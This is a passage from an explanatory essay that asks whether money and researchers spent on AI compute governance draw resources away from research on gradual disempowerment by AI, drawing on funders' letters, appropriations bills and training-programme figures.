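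Congress funds both Commerce bodies through the annual bill for commerce, justice and science. It funds the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would do much of the work of measuring AI's effect on jobs, through a different bill, for labour, health and education. An extra million dollars for chip enforcement therefore competes more directly with model testing than with labour research. It could still reduce labour research indirectly, since Congress first splits a total among the bills.

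### One pool for chips and disempowerment

Crowding out is more plausible within the community that worries about existential risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, names four organisations where someone might research gradual disempowerment: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (which led the paper by Kulveit and colleagues), Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient paid for a compute workshop, employs researchers who could study disempowerment, and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, whose advice sends people to either subject.

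Smaller funders combine the subjects too. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund covers technical safety and AI governance, including "post-AGI governance", or how to run a society in which AI can do what people do. Grants for chip verification and for research on disempowerment could come from the same budget.

A shared budget doesn't show which work loses money when compute governance gets more. Coefficient tries to spend so that the last dollar in each of its funds does about the same amount of good. If it followed that rule perfectly, a new compute grant would replace the weakest grant anywhere in its portfolio, which might be one for housing reform. In practice, money doesn't move that freely. In a letter, the chief executive acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", where one fund gains only what another loses,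 but doesn't identify which subjects lost money.

Funding may also soon grow enough to make such choices rarer. The *Bulletin* projects that in 2026 Coefficient's giving to AI safety will reach $1 billion and Longview's $350 million. These are rough guesses. Longview's figure comes from doubling its total for the first six months, and Coefficient warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

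If money does become plentiful, grantmakers' time will matter more. Coefficient's letter describes a conflict between giving more to existing grantees and helping create new ones, which takes far more work per dollar at first. Suppose a grant officer can renew a compute institute's $2 million grant in 20 hours, but needs 200 hours to find a founder for a disempowerment institute and make a $500,000 grant to it. An officer under pressure to spend would choose the renewal, even if the new institute would do more good. Any young field has this disadvantage, and the governance call added to it by discouraging proposals for new organisations with broad aims.

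Coefficient says it now wants its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves, which could help disempowerment research if they see a gap there. Outsiders could check whether that research lost funding to compute work if Coefficient published the subjects of its governance grants and of the proposals it nearly funded.

### Who could do the work

There appears to be no public count of specialists in either compute governance or gradual disempowerment, so nobody can say how many people have moved from one to the other. The skills the two fields need seem to overlap only partly. The compute workshop was meant for experts in the infrastructure behind large models, chip design and governance. For work on disempowerment, 80,000 Hours recommends philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science, as well as machine learning. A chip designer who left compute governance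 would probably return to designing chips, but a policy researcher could work in either field, so the two fields could compete for policy researchers.

Many people want to enter AI safety. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient funds, takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4–7% of applicants. With so many turned away, adding a fellow who works on compute doesn't have to reduce the number of people available for structural research. But not all of these applicants are qualified. In early 2025, Coefficient named shortages of talent and money as main obstacles to technical safety work, and a new field also needs experienced people to lead it.

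AI companies compete for those people as well. Coefficient writes in its letter that some candidates it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that they consider such work about as useful as grantmaking. The funder also lost several of its longest-serving researchers on broad AI strategy in 2025, including Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power. It writes that it regrets the departures but is glad that other organizations, such as Forethought, now do this kind of research.
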